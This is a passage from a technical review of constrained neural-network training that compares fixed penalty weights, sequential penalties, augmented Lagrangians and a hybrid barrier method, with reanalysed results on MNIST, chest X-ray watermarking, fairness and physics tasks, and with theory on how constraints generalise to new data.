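The standard measure of the concavity is the **duality gap**. For each λ, let d(λ) be the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all models. This value never exceeds the best feasible task loss, because the term λ·(g − b) is zero or negative at the best feasible model. Raising and lowering λ in response to the constraint amounts to searching for the λ that maximizes d(λ). The duality gap is the best feasible loss minus that maximum.

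In the running example, d(λ) = λ − λ²/4. Its maximum is 1, at λ = 2, and the best feasible loss is also 1, so there is no gap. On the cosine problem with b = 0.5, the minimum that defines d(λ) is always at one of the two ends of the interval, so d(λ) is the smaller of 1 − λ/2 and λ/2. Its maximum is 0.5, at λ = 1, while the best feasible loss is 0.87, which leaves a gap of 0.37.

The value 0.5 is the average task loss of a coin toss between x = 0 and x = π/2, which also has an average constraint value of 0.5, exactly at the limit. The best multiplier therefore describes a mixture of two models, one of which always breaks the constraint. This is why older convergence results for nonconvex problems often required choosing at random among all the models from a training run. Elenter and colleagues consider that impractical because it requires storing every model, and they add that it makes decisions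 harder to explain.

A sufficiently flexible network removes most of the advantage of mixing. If the losses are convex in the outputs, averaging two networks' outputs does at least as well as choosing between the networks by coin toss, on both the task and the constraint. A single network that can closely imitate the averaged outputs can therefore do nearly as well as the mixture.

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* turns this into a bound. Let ν be the largest distance from any such averaged function to the nearest function the network can represent, let M limit how fast the losses change with the outputs, and let Λ measure the size of the multipliers. Under the paper's other conditions, which include a strictly feasible model, the gap is at most

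(1 + Λ)·M·ν.

Like the near-feasibility bound of Elenter and colleagues, this bound shrinks as the network becomes more flexible and grows with the multipliers. There is no gap over the full set of averaged functions. For classification, this can hold even when the losses are not convex, provided that no single input has positive probability.

### What theory says about the trained model

A small gap means that the multipliers predict the best achievable loss accurately, but training may still return an infeasible model. The near-feasibility theorem of Elenter and colleagues addresses feasibility for average constraints, but its bound on the constraint values shrinks only with the square root of ν. If ν falls by a factor of 100 and everything else stays the same, the bound on the gap also falls by a factor of 100, but the bound on the constraint values falls only by a factor of 10.

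In the COMPAS experiment, the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the model became more flexible, which matches the direction of the theorem. The final model also did about as well as picking a model at random from the run for each prediction, which suggests that the random choice is often unnecessary.

Bosák and colleagues correctly object that the theorem concerns exact minimisers of the Lagrangian, not the models that training produces. Elenter and colleagues have another result that allows approximate minimisation while the multipliers are changing, but the model whose constraints it bounds is still an exact minimiser at the best multipliers found. The theorem also assumes that the constraints have independent derivatives at the ideal solution, which Elenter and colleagues themselves describe as hard to guarantee.

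An augmented Lagrangian can close the gap without any assumption about flexibility. On the cosine problem with b = 0.5 and λ = 0.58, a τ above about 4.6 puts the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian at π/6, where its value is 0.87, the best feasible loss. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, prove that the gap closes in general if the functions are continuous, the task loss has a lower bound, and the set of nearly feasible models with good task loss is closed and bounded. Their proof optimises over both τ and λ.

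They also prove that the models from successive rounds become feasible in the limit, without mixing. This requires λ and τ to approach their best values and each round to come ever closer to the global minimum of the augmented Lagrangian. If λ stays bounded, the task loss also approaches the best feasible loss. The convergence theorem for sequential penalties requires only a small gradient from each round, but it guarantees only a KKT point. In practice, nobody can confirm that the stronger result applies to a large network, because nobody can check that the network is close to a global minimum.

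In practice, the augmented version helped on COMPAS. With the same settings for both methods, *AL-COLE* reports smoother multipliers, slightly better test accuracy and closer adherence to the constraints. Changing the recorded gender altered 7.6% of the final plain-Lagrangian model's predictions and 1.5% of the final augmented model's. Picking at random among the plain method's models did about as well as using the augmented method's final model, as one would expect if oscillation was the main problem.

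### A hybrid of multipliers, penalties and barriers

Bosák and colleagues combine learned multipliers with a scheduled penalty and a barrier, a term that discourages the model from getting close to a limit even while it is still within it. Their loss for one constraint is

f(θ) + λ·p·φ((g(θ) − b)/p),

where p is a positive scale and φ has two pieces. In the version with a logarithm, φ(t) = t + t²/2 for t of at least −1/2, and φ(t) = −¼·log(−2t) − 3/8 below that.

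Near and above the threshold, the first piece gives λ·(g − b) plus a quadratic penalty with weight λ/p, as in an augmented Lagrangian. Well below the threshold, the logarithmic piece applies. Its gradient shrinks as the model moves further inside the limit but never reaches zero, whereas the gradient of a violation penalty is zero everywhere inside the limit.

The multiplier update is a multiplication. With φ′ for the slope of φ, the basic rule is

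λ ← λ·φ′((g − b)/p).

The slope is 1 at the threshold, greater than 1 above it, and between 0 and 1 below it. λ therefore grows or shrinks by a percentage, so it has to start above zero. In the running example, with p = 1 and λ starting at 1, exact minimisation gives x = 1.333, 1.2 and 1.111 over three rounds. With p = 0.1, the first two rounds already give 1.083 and 1.008.

A smaller p therefore enforces the constraint more strongly, so shrinking p has a similar role to raising τ. The original method for convex problems shrinks every p towards zero. Bosák and colleagues shrink p mainly for violated constraints, and never below a set minimum. They also average each new λ with the old one, cap it, and add a term that keeps the parameters near their own recent average. Between updates, the model takes one ordinary optimizer step, for example with Adam. If p stays proportional to λ, the penalty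 weight λ/p is constant and the multiplier update becomes that of an augmented Lagrangian.

p has a minimum value because small batches bias φ on an average constraint, much as they bias a violation penalty. In the earlier example, three images have errors of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.020, and the limit on their mean is 0.01. With one image per batch and p = 0.01, the average p·φ is about +0.0017, which counts as a violation. With the true mean, it is −0.0018.

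Bosák and colleagues prove that, because φ is convex, any model that satisfies the batch version of the constraint also satisfies the real one. They also prove that the discrepancy is at most the variance of g across examples divided by 2Bp, where B is the batch size. This bound is inversely proportional to both B and p, so a very small p can rule out good models that satisfy the real constraint.

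## Which approach did better in side-by-side experiments?

No approach has clearly done better in experiments. The most direct comparison of fixed weights with sequential penalties is the MNIST study by Lanzillotta and colleagues, where a fixed weight of 1,000 met more constraints than any of the seven penalty schedules. Other studies report large gains from constrained training, but several of them tried only one or two fixed weights.

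### Digits that the network must also redraw

The task was to identify digits while reconstructing every image with an error of at most 0.01. Lanzillotta and colleagues tried three fixed weights and seven schedules for the linear violation penalty. They ran each for 250 epochs with three random seeds and the same optimiser settings.

A reference network trained only to identify digits got 97.97% of the test digits right but exceeded the reconstruction error limit on every image. Its mean reconstruction error was 0.114, the same as for a completely black image. Meeting the limit would require cutting that error by more than 90%.

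The table gives test results averaged over the seeds. Each schedule multiplies τ by γ after every epoch, so its weight in the last epoch is τ₀·γ²⁴⁹.

| Method | Weight in last epoch | Test accuracy | Images within limit | Mean error | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, c = 10 | 10 | 97.7% | 18.0% | 0.0174 | 0.0079 |
| Fixed, c = 100 | 100 | 97.1% | 68.6% | 0.0086 | 0.0015 |
| Fixed, c = 1,000 | 1,000 | 95.5% | 82.5% | 0.0067 | 0.0007 |
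| τ₀ = 10, γ = 1.01 | 119 | 97.3% | 53.4% | 0.0107 | 0.0022 |
| τ₀ = 100, γ = 1.005 | 346 | 97.0% | 68.1% | 0.0091 | 0.0012 |
| τ₀ = 50, γ = 1.01 | 596 | 96.7% | 70.3% | 0.0088 | 0.0011 |
| τ₀ = 100, γ = 1.01 | 1,190 | 96.5% | 73.8% | 0.0085 | 0.0009 |
| τ₀ = 200, γ = 1.01 | 2,380 | 96.2% | 74.9% | 0.0083 | 0.0009 |
| τ₀ = 1,000, γ = 1.01 | 11,900 | 94.9% | 74.3% | 0.0083 | 0.0009 |
| τ₀ = 100, γ = 1.02 | 13,900 | 95.3% | 74.6% | 0.0083 | 0.0009 |

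The paper labels its violations as multiples of 10⁻⁴, but they are consistent with its mean errors only if the unit is 10⁻³, which is the unit used for the last column.

No run met every constraint, even on the training images. The fixed weight of 1,000 came closest, with 85.2% of training images within the limit, compared with 84.2% for the schedule with τ₀ = 100 and γ = 1.02. The fixed weight also had higher training accuracy (95.6% against 95.2%). On test images, it led the schedule by 0.2 percentage points in accuracy and by 8 points in the share of images within the limit. The next section discusses this difference between training and test results.

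In training, the schedule produced smaller violations on average, with a mean of 0.0003 against 0.0005 for the fixed weight. Dividing each mean by the share of images over the limit gives an average excess among those images of 0.0019 under the schedule and 0.0036 under the fixed weight. This difference could matter more than one percentage point in the share of constraints met if a slightly blurred digit is harmless and a badly blurred one is not. On test images, the average excess was 0.0035 under the schedule and 0.0040 under the fixed weight, but the fixed weight had the smaller mean violation because fewer of its images were over the limit.

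The fixed weight also kept reducing errors that were already acceptable, as expected from its formula. Its mean training error was 0.0064, compared with 0.0077 for the schedule, although both kept about the same share of images within the limit. Lanzillotta and colleagues found the same pattern in the full distribution of errors, and they argue that stopping near the threshold avoids unnecessary drops in accuracy. The distribution supports the claim that the schedule stops near the threshold, but in this pair of runs the fixed-weight model was slightly more accurate, despite its lower reconstruction error.

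A random mixture of two fixed-weight models is a useful baseline for the schedules in the middle of the table. For each test image, the mixture uses the model trained with a weight of 1,000 with 35% probability and the model trained with a weight of 100 otherwise. On average, this gives an accuracy of 96.5% and keeps 73.5% of images within the limit. The schedule with τ₀ = 100 and γ = 1.01 achieved 96.5% and 73.8%. For three other schedules (τ₀ = 50, τ₀ = 200, and γ = 1.005), a mixture with the same accuracy keeps between 1 and 2 percentage points more images within the limit than the schedule does.

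So these four schedules did about as well as choosing at random between two untuned fixed weights. The schedule with τ₀ = 10 beat a mixture of the weights 10 and 100 by about 6 points, but that mixture is a weak baseline because the two weights give such different results. The study didn't test a fixed weight of 30 or 300, so it can't show that a schedule gives a better trade-off than a tuned weight.

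### Are schedules easier to set?

Lanzillotta and colleagues also conclude that the fixed weight is more delicate to tune, and the data partly support this. Raising the fixed weight from 10 to 1,000 moved the share of test images within the limit from 18% to 83%. Raising τ₀ by the same factor, with γ = 1.01, moved it only from 53% to 74%. With the sequential penalty, someone who doesn't know the right scale is therefore less likely to end up with a model that largely fails to meet the limit.

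Accuracy was no steadier, though, falling by 2.2 points over the range of fixed weights and by 2.5 points over the range of starting weights. The two ranges also differ in strength, because even the schedule that starts at 10 ends at 119, above the middle fixed weight. A comparison with fixed weights from 100 to 10,000 would have left out the run in which the requirement had little or no effect, which accounts for most of the spread.

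Accuracy kept falling as the final weight on the linear penalty rose from 1,190 to 11,900, although in theory such a penalty should still work when its weight is larger than necessary. The theory describes the minimum of the penalised loss when a feasible model exists. In these runs, roughly one training image in six still exceeded the limit at the highest weights, and each of those images added a full-strength penalty gradient to the updates of the shared parameters. The step size, fixed at 0.001, may also have been too large for the later epochs.

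Unlike a fixed-weight loss term, a schedule ignores images within the limit and raises its weight over time. The experiment did not separate these two effects, for example by testing a linear violation penalty with a constant τ of 1,000, so it is unclear whether raising the weight contributed to the steadier results or the threshold alone produced them.

### Linear and quadratic penalties

Two pairs of MNIST runs show how much better the linear penalty worked. Within each pair, the mean violation is almost the same. All results are from training, and the schedules use γ = 1.01.

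| Method | Training accuracy | Images within limit | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, τ₀ = 10 | 98.4% | 51.9% | 0.00220 |
| Quadratic, τ₀ = 1,000 | 98.4% | 44.2% | 0.00221 |
| Linear, τ₀ = 50 | 97.5% | 72.7% | 0.00083 |
| Quadratic, τ₀ = 10,000 | 97.2% | 64.6% | 0.00085 |
| Fixed, c = 100 | 98.3% | 68.5% | 0.00146 |

In both pairs, the linear penalty kept about 8 percentage points more of the images within the limit, with equal or better accuracy. Total violation was almost the same, but the quadratic penalty spread it over more images because its gradient shrinks near the limit.

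A quadratic schedule with τ₀ = 100 was even weaker, with only 11.5% of training images within the limit. For each of the other quadratic runs, Lanzillotta and colleagues found a linear run that had higher accuracy and met more constraints.

The last row of the table gives the theory less support. An untuned fixed weight of 100 beat the quadratic schedule with τ₀ = 10,000 on accuracy and on the share of images within the limit, for both training and test images, though its mean violation was larger. The quadratic schedule is the version of the sequential method with a convergence proof, and the share of images within the limit is the most important measure for a sample-wise constraint.

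### Messages hidden in chest X-rays

The second application of Lanzillotta and colleagues is hiding messages in medical images. Hospitals can do this to record where an image came from, for instance, but the message must not spoil the image for diagnosis. HiDDeN, a watermarking system from 2018, trains one network to embed the message and another to recover it. Its loss adds the errors in the recovered message, the distortion of the image, and a term from a third network trained to detect watermarked images.

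Lanzillotta and colleagues removed the distortion term and required each image to reach a minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of how closely the marked image matches the original. They trained separate models with thresholds of 30, 40 and 50 decibels. These limits allow a typical pixel to change by about 3%, 1% or 0.3% of the full range, respectively. They used 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, and 200-bit messages.

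The average PSNR of each constrained model rose quickly and settled above its threshold, as expected, because the limit applies to every image and not to the mean. The unmodified HiDDeN model, with its distortion weight fixed at 0.7, ended with image PSNRs centred around 30 decibels.

To measure the effect on diagnosis, Lanzillotta and colleagues ran a classifier for 14 chest conditions on the test images before and after watermarking. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with a given condition above a random patient without it.

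| Watermarking model | Average change in AUROC | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN, fixed weight 0.7 | −0.087 | 0.200 (emphysema) |
| PSNR of at least 30 | −0.013 | 0.023 (nodule) |
| PSNR of at least 40 | less than 0.001 | 0.002 (emphysema) |
| PSNR of at least 50 | less than 0.001 | 0.001 (effusion) |

HiDDeN's watermarks lowered the score for emphysema from 0.91 to 0.71, which would make the classifier far less useful. With a threshold of 40 decibels, the watermark had almost no effect on any of the conditions.

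But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of image quality. HiDDeN, the only fixed-weight model, was tested at one setting and produced the lowest-quality images of the four models. A larger distortion weight would also have produced cleaner images, and perhaps the same diagnosis scores. Even the 30-decibel model does not match HiDDeN's image quality, because its average PSNR was above 30 while HiDDeN's was about 30. A fair test would tune HiDDeN's weight until its images averaged, say, 42 decibels and compare it with a constrained model of the same average quality.

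The images improved, but the decoder also misread a larger share of the message bits with each increase in the threshold. Lanzillotta and colleagues show these error rates only in a chart, without giving numbers. They also switched off the part of HiDDeN that damages images during training to make the message robust, so the error rates would probably be higher after compression or cropping.

### Earlier comparisons with few fixed weights

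Dener, Miller and colleagues (2020) also used a single fixed weight as the baseline in an earlier plasma physics study, *Training neural networks under physical constraints using a stochastic augmented Lagrangian approach*. They wanted to speed up a simulation of the plasma in fusion reactors. The simulation repeatedly calculates how collisions change the velocities of particles, and the time this takes grows with the square of the number of particle species. A neural network could replace the calculation, but only if its output conserves mass, momentum and energy. Because small errors would build up over thousands of collision steps, each step needs a relative error of about 10⁻⁵ or less.

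Dener and colleagues compared two training methods on about 104,000 simulated examples. The first added a quadratic penalty to the loss for violating the conservation laws, which are equality constraints, with a fixed weight of 0.3 that they had tuned by hand. The second was an augmented Lagrangian method that started with a penalty weight of 100. After each pass through the data, it updated the multipliers if the violation had fallen enough, and otherwise doubled the penalty weight.

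After 30 passes with each method, the augmented Lagrangian kept the median violation on unseen examples to 10⁻⁶ or less for all three laws. The fixed penalty did only slightly better than the 10⁻³ that a network reached without any constraint. The augmented Lagrangian's nearly thousandfold improvement over the fixed penalty made an otherwise unusable network accurate enough for the simulation.

The result is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence about why. A quadratic penalty leaves a constraint violation roughly inversely proportional to its weight, and the augmented Lagrangian started with a weight more than 100 times as large. Dener and colleagues did not run a sequential penalty without multipliers, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the rising weight alone.

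The augmented Lagrangian also predicted the effect of collisions more accurately. A constraint cannot lower the minimum achievable task loss, so the gain must come from better progress during training or better results on new inputs. In this case the constraint hardly conflicts with the task, since the training examples obey the conservation laws. The method also reset the step size to its initial value in every round, which may have helped by itself.

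Lavado, Soares and Micheletti (2023), in *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks*, applied the same augmented Lagrangian algorithm to image classification. Their constraints required a network's parameters to be small and the rows or columns of its weight matrices to be perpendicular to one another. For each method, they averaged the results of 50 to 100 runs with different settings. With the VGG11 network on CIFAR-10, the augmented Lagrangian had an average accuracy of 87% and an average violation of 100, compared with 62% and 339 for fixed penalties. With ResNet13, the augmented Lagrangian was again more accurate, at 88% compared with 71%, but fixed penalties had the smaller average violation, at 276 compared with 323.

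Averages over many settings measure how badly a method does when its settings are chosen carelessly, so they don't show which method is better after tuning. Accuracy in the VGG11 runs had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points with fixed penalties and 0.2 with the augmented Lagrangian, so some of the fixed weights probably did far better than the average. Some of the setups were also weak. On MNIST, the average accuracies of Lavado and colleagues ranged from 70% to 83%, while the simple network of Lanzillotta and colleagues reached 98%.

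*Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares learned multipliers with fixed coefficients of 0 and 1. Early in training, the learned multipliers gave the lowest restoration loss, and the coefficient of 1 gave a much higher loss than the other two settings. The comparison included no coefficient between 0 and 1, so it mainly shows that 1 was too large at the start of training.

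### Up to 9,900 fairness constraints

Larger benchmarks mostly compare constrained methods with one another. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) observed that none of the many existing algorithms is standard or widely accepted, and built a set of fairness tasks from US Census data. According to Bosák and colleagues, a smoothed augmented Lagrangian performed best in that study.

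Bosák and colleagues then tested it against their own hybrid of multipliers, penalties and barriers, and against a switching method that takes steps on either the task or the constraints. In four of their tasks, the average losses of any two groups may differ by at most 0.1. The groups are defined by sex and marital status, by sex and age, or by image class. With 100 image classes, comparing every pair in both directions gives 9,900 constraints.

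The table shows the training loss and, in brackets, the largest violation for ordinary Adam, which ignored the constraints. The three constrained methods had violations of at most 0.006 on all four tasks. The last column is the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability.

| Task | Constraints | Adam | Hybrid | Augmented Lagrangian | Switching | Equal guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
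| Income, US census | 30 | 0.305 (0.210) | 0.350 | 0.351 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| Occupation, Dutch census | 306 | 0.394 (0.497) | 0.470 | 0.478 | 0.669 | 0.693 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 90 | 0.161 (0.167) | 0.016 | 1.380 | 2.203 | 2.303 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 9,900 | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.001 | 4.577 | 4.587 | 4.605 |

On the two census tasks, the hybrid and the augmented Lagrangian removed almost all of the constraint violation with a moderate increase in loss. The switching method also removed almost all of it, but increased the loss much more.

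In the CIFAR-100 row, the augmented Lagrangian and the switching method satisfied all 9,900 constraints, but their losses were almost the same as those from assigning equal probability to every class. A model that has learned nothing does equally badly on every class, so it is perfectly fair by this definition. Ordinary Adam also met the constraints, without enforcing them, because it fitted the training images so well that the loss was close to zero for every class. The row therefore shows that the hybrid can train a network under thousands of constraints where the other two methods could not, but the constraints did not exclude the solution Adam found.

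On CIFAR-10, the hybrid reached a lower training loss than Adam, which was trained without constraints. Bosák and colleagues suggest that the constraints stop training from concentrating on the easier classes. Their choice of runs may also have contributed. For each method they report the setting with the lowest loss among those that met the constraints, or, if none did, the setting that came closest to meeting them. Adam's reported run violated the constraints, so it wasn't chosen for its loss, and another learning rate may have given a lower one. They also tried 360 settings for the hybrid, 100 for the augmented Lagrangian and only 5 for Adam.

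The hybrid's success depended heavily on averaging each new multiplier with the old one. Without averaging, the best loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.016 to 2.117, close to the loss from random guessing. The quadratic term in the augmented Lagrangian mattered less consistently. The best settings included it for both image tasks but not for either census task. In fine-tuning experiments with language models, *Every Sample Counts* found that the augmented Lagrangian outperformed the plain one.

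All of these figures describe the training data, because Bosák and colleagues wanted to compare the methods purely as optimisers and used no separate test set. For the final comparison, they report losses instead of accuracies. They also averaged each constraint's value over five random seeds before checking it against the limit, so a run slightly under the limit can offset one slightly over it.

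### Networks that solve physics equations

Only the physics tasks of Bosák and colleagues include a fixed-weight baseline. In these tasks, a network learns a function that must satisfy a differential equation inside a region and match given values at the region's edges or at the start time. The loss measures how far the function is from satisfying the equation. The constraints limit the mean squared error on each set of given values to 0.0001. The baseline adds those errors to the loss with a fixed weight, chosen from 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Each cell below gives the loss, then the largest constraint violation.

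| Equation | Adam, fixed weight | Hybrid | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmholtz | 0.153; 0.0085 | 4,010; 0.0001 | 5,347; 0.0000 |
| Burgers | 0.000; 0.4901 | 0.000; 0.0000 | 0.000; 0.0000 |
| Klein–Gordon | 14.4; 79.9 | 0.252; 0.0002 | 0.243; 0.0014 |

On the Helmholtz equation, the constrained methods kept the edge values within the limit but mostly failed to solve the equation. The required edge value is zero, so a function that is zero everywhere meets the constraint perfectly, but its loss is about 6,684. The average losses and their standard deviations are consistent with three of the hybrid's five runs and four of the augmented Lagrangian's five ending at this zero function, while the others came close to solving the equation. Those splits would give average losses of about 4,010 and 5,347. The fixed weight gave a far more useful answer, although it exceeded the limit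 on the edge values. Its weight was 10, the largest that Bosák and colleagues tried, so a larger one might have reduced the violation.

On the Burgers equation, the fixed-weight run seems to have ended at the zero function. This function satisfies the equation, which explains the loss of 0.000, but it does not match the required values at the start time. Its violation would be 0.4901, the same as the reported figure. The run used a learning rate of 0.05, ten times that of the two successful constrained methods, so the learning rate may have contributed to the failure as much as the fixed weight did.

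Constrained training most clearly outperformed the fixed weight on the Klein–Gordon equation. Both constrained methods had small losses and came close to the limits, while the fixed weight had large losses and missed the limits by a wide margin. Its violation averaged 79.9 with a standard deviation of 158, which is what one very bad run out of five would produce.

### Running time

Constrained training adds little to the time for each epoch. Bosák and colleagues timed an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with between 100 and 9,900 constraints. At 9,900, an epoch took 1.84 seconds for Adam with a fixed-weight term, 1.98 for the augmented Lagrangian and 2.26 for the hybrid. The hybrid was about 23% slower than Adam, within the factor of 1.3 that they report across the benchmark. The times barely changed with the number of constraints, partly because all 9,900 constraints compare the same 100 class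 averages, so each additional constraint needs little more than a subtraction. Thousands of constraints that each required a separate pass through the network would take much longer.

Tuning can take far more time than enforcing the constraints. At 2.26 seconds per epoch, trying all 360 configurations of the hybrid for 40 epochs with five seeds takes about 45 hours. A search over five fixed weights and five learning rates, with the same epochs and seeds, takes less than three hours. A practitioner would search much less widely, but the time saved by not tuning a fixed weight depends on how many other hyperparameters the replacement adds.

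## Does a requirement met on the training data hold on new inputs?

Training enforces a requirement only on the examples it uses. On MNIST, the share of images within the reconstruction limit was almost 10 percentage points lower in the test set than in the training set for the schedule with the highest final weight, but less than 3 points lower for the fixed weight of 1,000. This is likely because a violation penalty leaves many training images just inside the limit, so similar new images can easily fall just outside it, while a fixed weight leaves a margin. Training with a stricter threshold, such as 0.009 when the real limit is 0.01, can create a margin with a violation penalty too, but would probably reduce performance on the task.

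A margin helps, but no training scheme can guarantee by itself that a requirement met on the training data will hold on new inputs. Fixed weights, rising weights and learned multipliers all take their gradients from the training examples, so none of them can distinguish between two models that behave identically on those examples, even if one breaks the limit on every other input.

### What counts as success

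Learning theory gives conditions under which a low training loss implies a low loss on new data. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that, for a fixed-weight loss, these guarantees apply to the total and not to the requirement inside it. Suppose the weight is 10 and, on the training images, the task loss is 0.10 and the reconstruction error is 0.008, for a total of 0.18. On new images the task loss might be 0.06 and the error 0.012. The total is still 0.18, but the error now exceeds the limit of 0.01.

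They therefore define success for the task and the constraints separately. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A class of models is **probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learnable** if, given enough examples from any data distribution, some procedure returns a model that meets three conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Its task loss on new data is at most ε above the best that any model satisfying the constraints can achieve.
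- For each average constraint, the mean of g on new data is at most b + ε.
- For each constraint on individual inputs, g ≤ b holds except on a set of inputs with total probability at most ε.

The tolerance ε means different things in the last two conditions. If ε = 0.001 and the average reconstruction error is limited to 0.01, the average on new images could be as high as 0.011. If the limit applies to each image instead, at least 99.9% of new images must have an error of 0.01 or less, but the definition doesn't limit the error on the rest.

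Chamon and Ribeiro argue that constraints do not make learning fundamentally harder. Their theorem asks for a number of examples proportional to

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

as in learning without constraints. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much data. For neural networks, d is typically at least as large as the number of parameters. With d = 413,000, the size of the MNIST network, and ε = 0.1, the ratio is about 41 million, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. The formula shows how the guarantee scales but is of no practical use for a network like this.

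A fresh test set gives a much more precise answer for one finished model. If the model breaks a limit on more than 1% of inputs, the chance of seeing no violation among 300 random inputs is below 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 tests without a violation support a violation rate under 1% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a rate under one in a million requires about 3 million tests without a violation. The test inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and must not have been used to train or choose the model.

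### Averages and individual inputs fail differently

The 2020 theorem was too strong for average constraints. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, a later paper by Chamon, Ribeiro and two colleagues, gives a counterexample with only two candidate models. Model A has a loss of 1/16 and model B has a loss of 1/8. Two constraints apply to model A, requiring the mean of a random quantity to be at most zero and at least zero. The quantity's true mean is zero, so A is the best feasible model. In any sample, however, the mean is slightly above or below zero, so A appears to break one of the constraints and training picks B. More data bring the sample mean closer to zero but never exactly to it, so the chosen model has twice the best feasible loss however large the sample is.

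Loosening both thresholds by a little more than the sampling error would make A acceptable again. In other problems, the looser thresholds might also admit models that perform better only because they break the real constraints.

When a constraint applies to every input, training never wrongly excludes the best feasible model, because that model meets the constraint on all inputs and therefore on any sample. The sample can only make the problem look easier than it is, by leaving out the inputs on which the constraint is hardest to meet.

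Positive results exist for both kinds of constraint. For average constraints, *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* assumes, among other conditions, that some model meets the constraints with a margin. Under these conditions, with high probability, at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian at the multipliers learned from the sample has a mean of at most b + ζ on new data. The sampling error ζ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples the constraint covers. A fairness requirement on a group with 100 examples therefore has about ten times the sampling error of a requirement on all 10,000. A larger network narrows the duality gap but usually increases ζ, so a smaller network or a looser constraint is preferable when data are scarce.

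When a constraint applies to individual inputs, the share of inputs that violate it is the average of a number that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If sample averages of this number are close to the true averages for every model in the class, a model with no violations in training has few on new data, whichever method trained it. The method's role is to bring the training violations to zero, which no run did on MNIST.

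### When rare inputs decide the answer

**Uniform convergence** means that sample averages are close to true averages for all models at once. It guarantees success in ordinary learning, but Boero and colleagues show that it is not enough when constraints must hold with probability one and the aim is also to estimate the best achievable loss.

Their example has one parameter, θ, and a random input x between 0 and 1:

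minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x.

Inputs arbitrarily close to 0 can occur, so the true solution is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. Training on N examples sets θ to the smallest x in the sample, which tends to be closer to 0 when small inputs are more common. The table compares inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a distribution in which the probability of an input below x is about e^(−1/x) when x is small. The values are typical sizes, not exact averages.

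| Examples | Even spread: θ | Even spread: loss | Rare small inputs: θ | Rare small inputs: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.145 | 0.731 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.000 | 0.072 | 0.860 |

In the second case, a thousand times as much data only halves θ. Other distributions make convergence even slower, so no single rate holds for all distributions. Yet uniform convergence holds in both cases, because the task loss doesn't depend on x and the sample average of θ − x approaches its true value at the usual rate of 1/√N.

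Violations are rare here, since only about one new input in N falls below the smallest x in the sample, but a violation can be as large as θ. The training loss of 0.731 is also misleading, because no fully compliant model can reach it. Boero and colleagues therefore strengthen the PACC definition to require that the loss be within ε of the best feasible value, whether above or below it.

The multipliers show where the difficulty comes from. With one multiplier per example, the smallest x in the sample carries all the weight, and its multiplier is about 2N. More generally, the multiplier of an input is

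λ(z) = (total weight the constraint needs at z) / (probability of z).

If a group of inputs needs a total weight of 2, its multiplier is 20 when the group makes up 10% of the data and 2,000 when it makes up 0.1%. Large multipliers therefore indicate inputs that matter a great deal to the solution but rarely appear in a sample.

Boero and colleagues prove that if no multiplier exceeds γ, the best value of the dual problem (the search for the best multipliers) on the sample differs from its true counterpart by at most

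2ζ₀ + γ·ζ,

with high probability, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the task loss and the constraint. In the example above, no finite γ exists, because all the weight falls on x = 0, which has probability zero.

### Capping the multipliers

Their remedy is to impose the bound. After each update, training resets any multiplier above γ to γ. For a given model, the Lagrangian term of one example then contributes at most

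max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ γ of λ·(g − b).

If g is above b, the maximum is γ·(g − b), at the largest allowed multiplier, λ = γ. If g is at or below b, the maximum is zero, at λ = 0. The maximum is therefore γ·max(0, g − b), a linear violation penalty with a fixed weight of γ. When there is no duality gap, capped multipliers and this penalty lead to the same best value.

With inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, a cap of 20 changes the example to

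minimise (θ − 1)² + 20·(θ²/2),

because θ²/2 is the average violation. The solution is θ = 2/22, or 0.091. Training can now estimate it without having to see inputs very close to 0, but about 9% of inputs break the original limit. A cap of 200 reduces this to about 1% and makes the bound on the sampling error almost ten times as large if ζ dominates it. The improved guarantee also applies to the relaxed problem and not to the original one. For a safety limit that must hold on rare inputs, this matters, because those are the inputs on which capping is most likely to loosen it.

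The equivalence also matters for deciding when to stop a sequential penalty method. Raising τ brings more training examples within the limit, but it also raises the cap in the corresponding Lagrangian problem, which weakens the bound for new data. The MNIST schedules followed this pattern. With a final weight of 119, the share of images within the limit was about the same on training and test data. The test share was 2 points below the training share at a weight of 596, and nearly 10 points below it at 13,900.

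Capping the multipliers can also improve the fit to new data when some constraints are unreasonable. Boero and colleagues fitted a polynomial to noisy samples of a sine wave, minimising its variation while requiring it to pass within a set distance of every sample. A cap of 1.3 relaxed the requirement at a small fraction of the points and gave a smoother curve that was closer to the sine wave.

### A test on coding tasks

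Boero and colleagues also tested the method on data from FLORA-Bench, a benchmark of workflows in which several AI agents divide up a task. Each input pairs a coding problem with a workflow, and the network predicts whether the workflow will solve the problem. The problems come from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP, and HumanEval supplies far fewer of the training examples.

One version minimised only the average loss. A second also required the loss on every example to stay below a threshold, and a third added a cap of 1 on the multipliers. Without the cap, the HumanEval examples received larger multipliers, as the theory predicts for a rare group. Nearly all test examples then had a loss below 1.5, while minimising only the average loss left a longer tail of large losses.

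The table gives the test results of the capped version relative to average-loss training.

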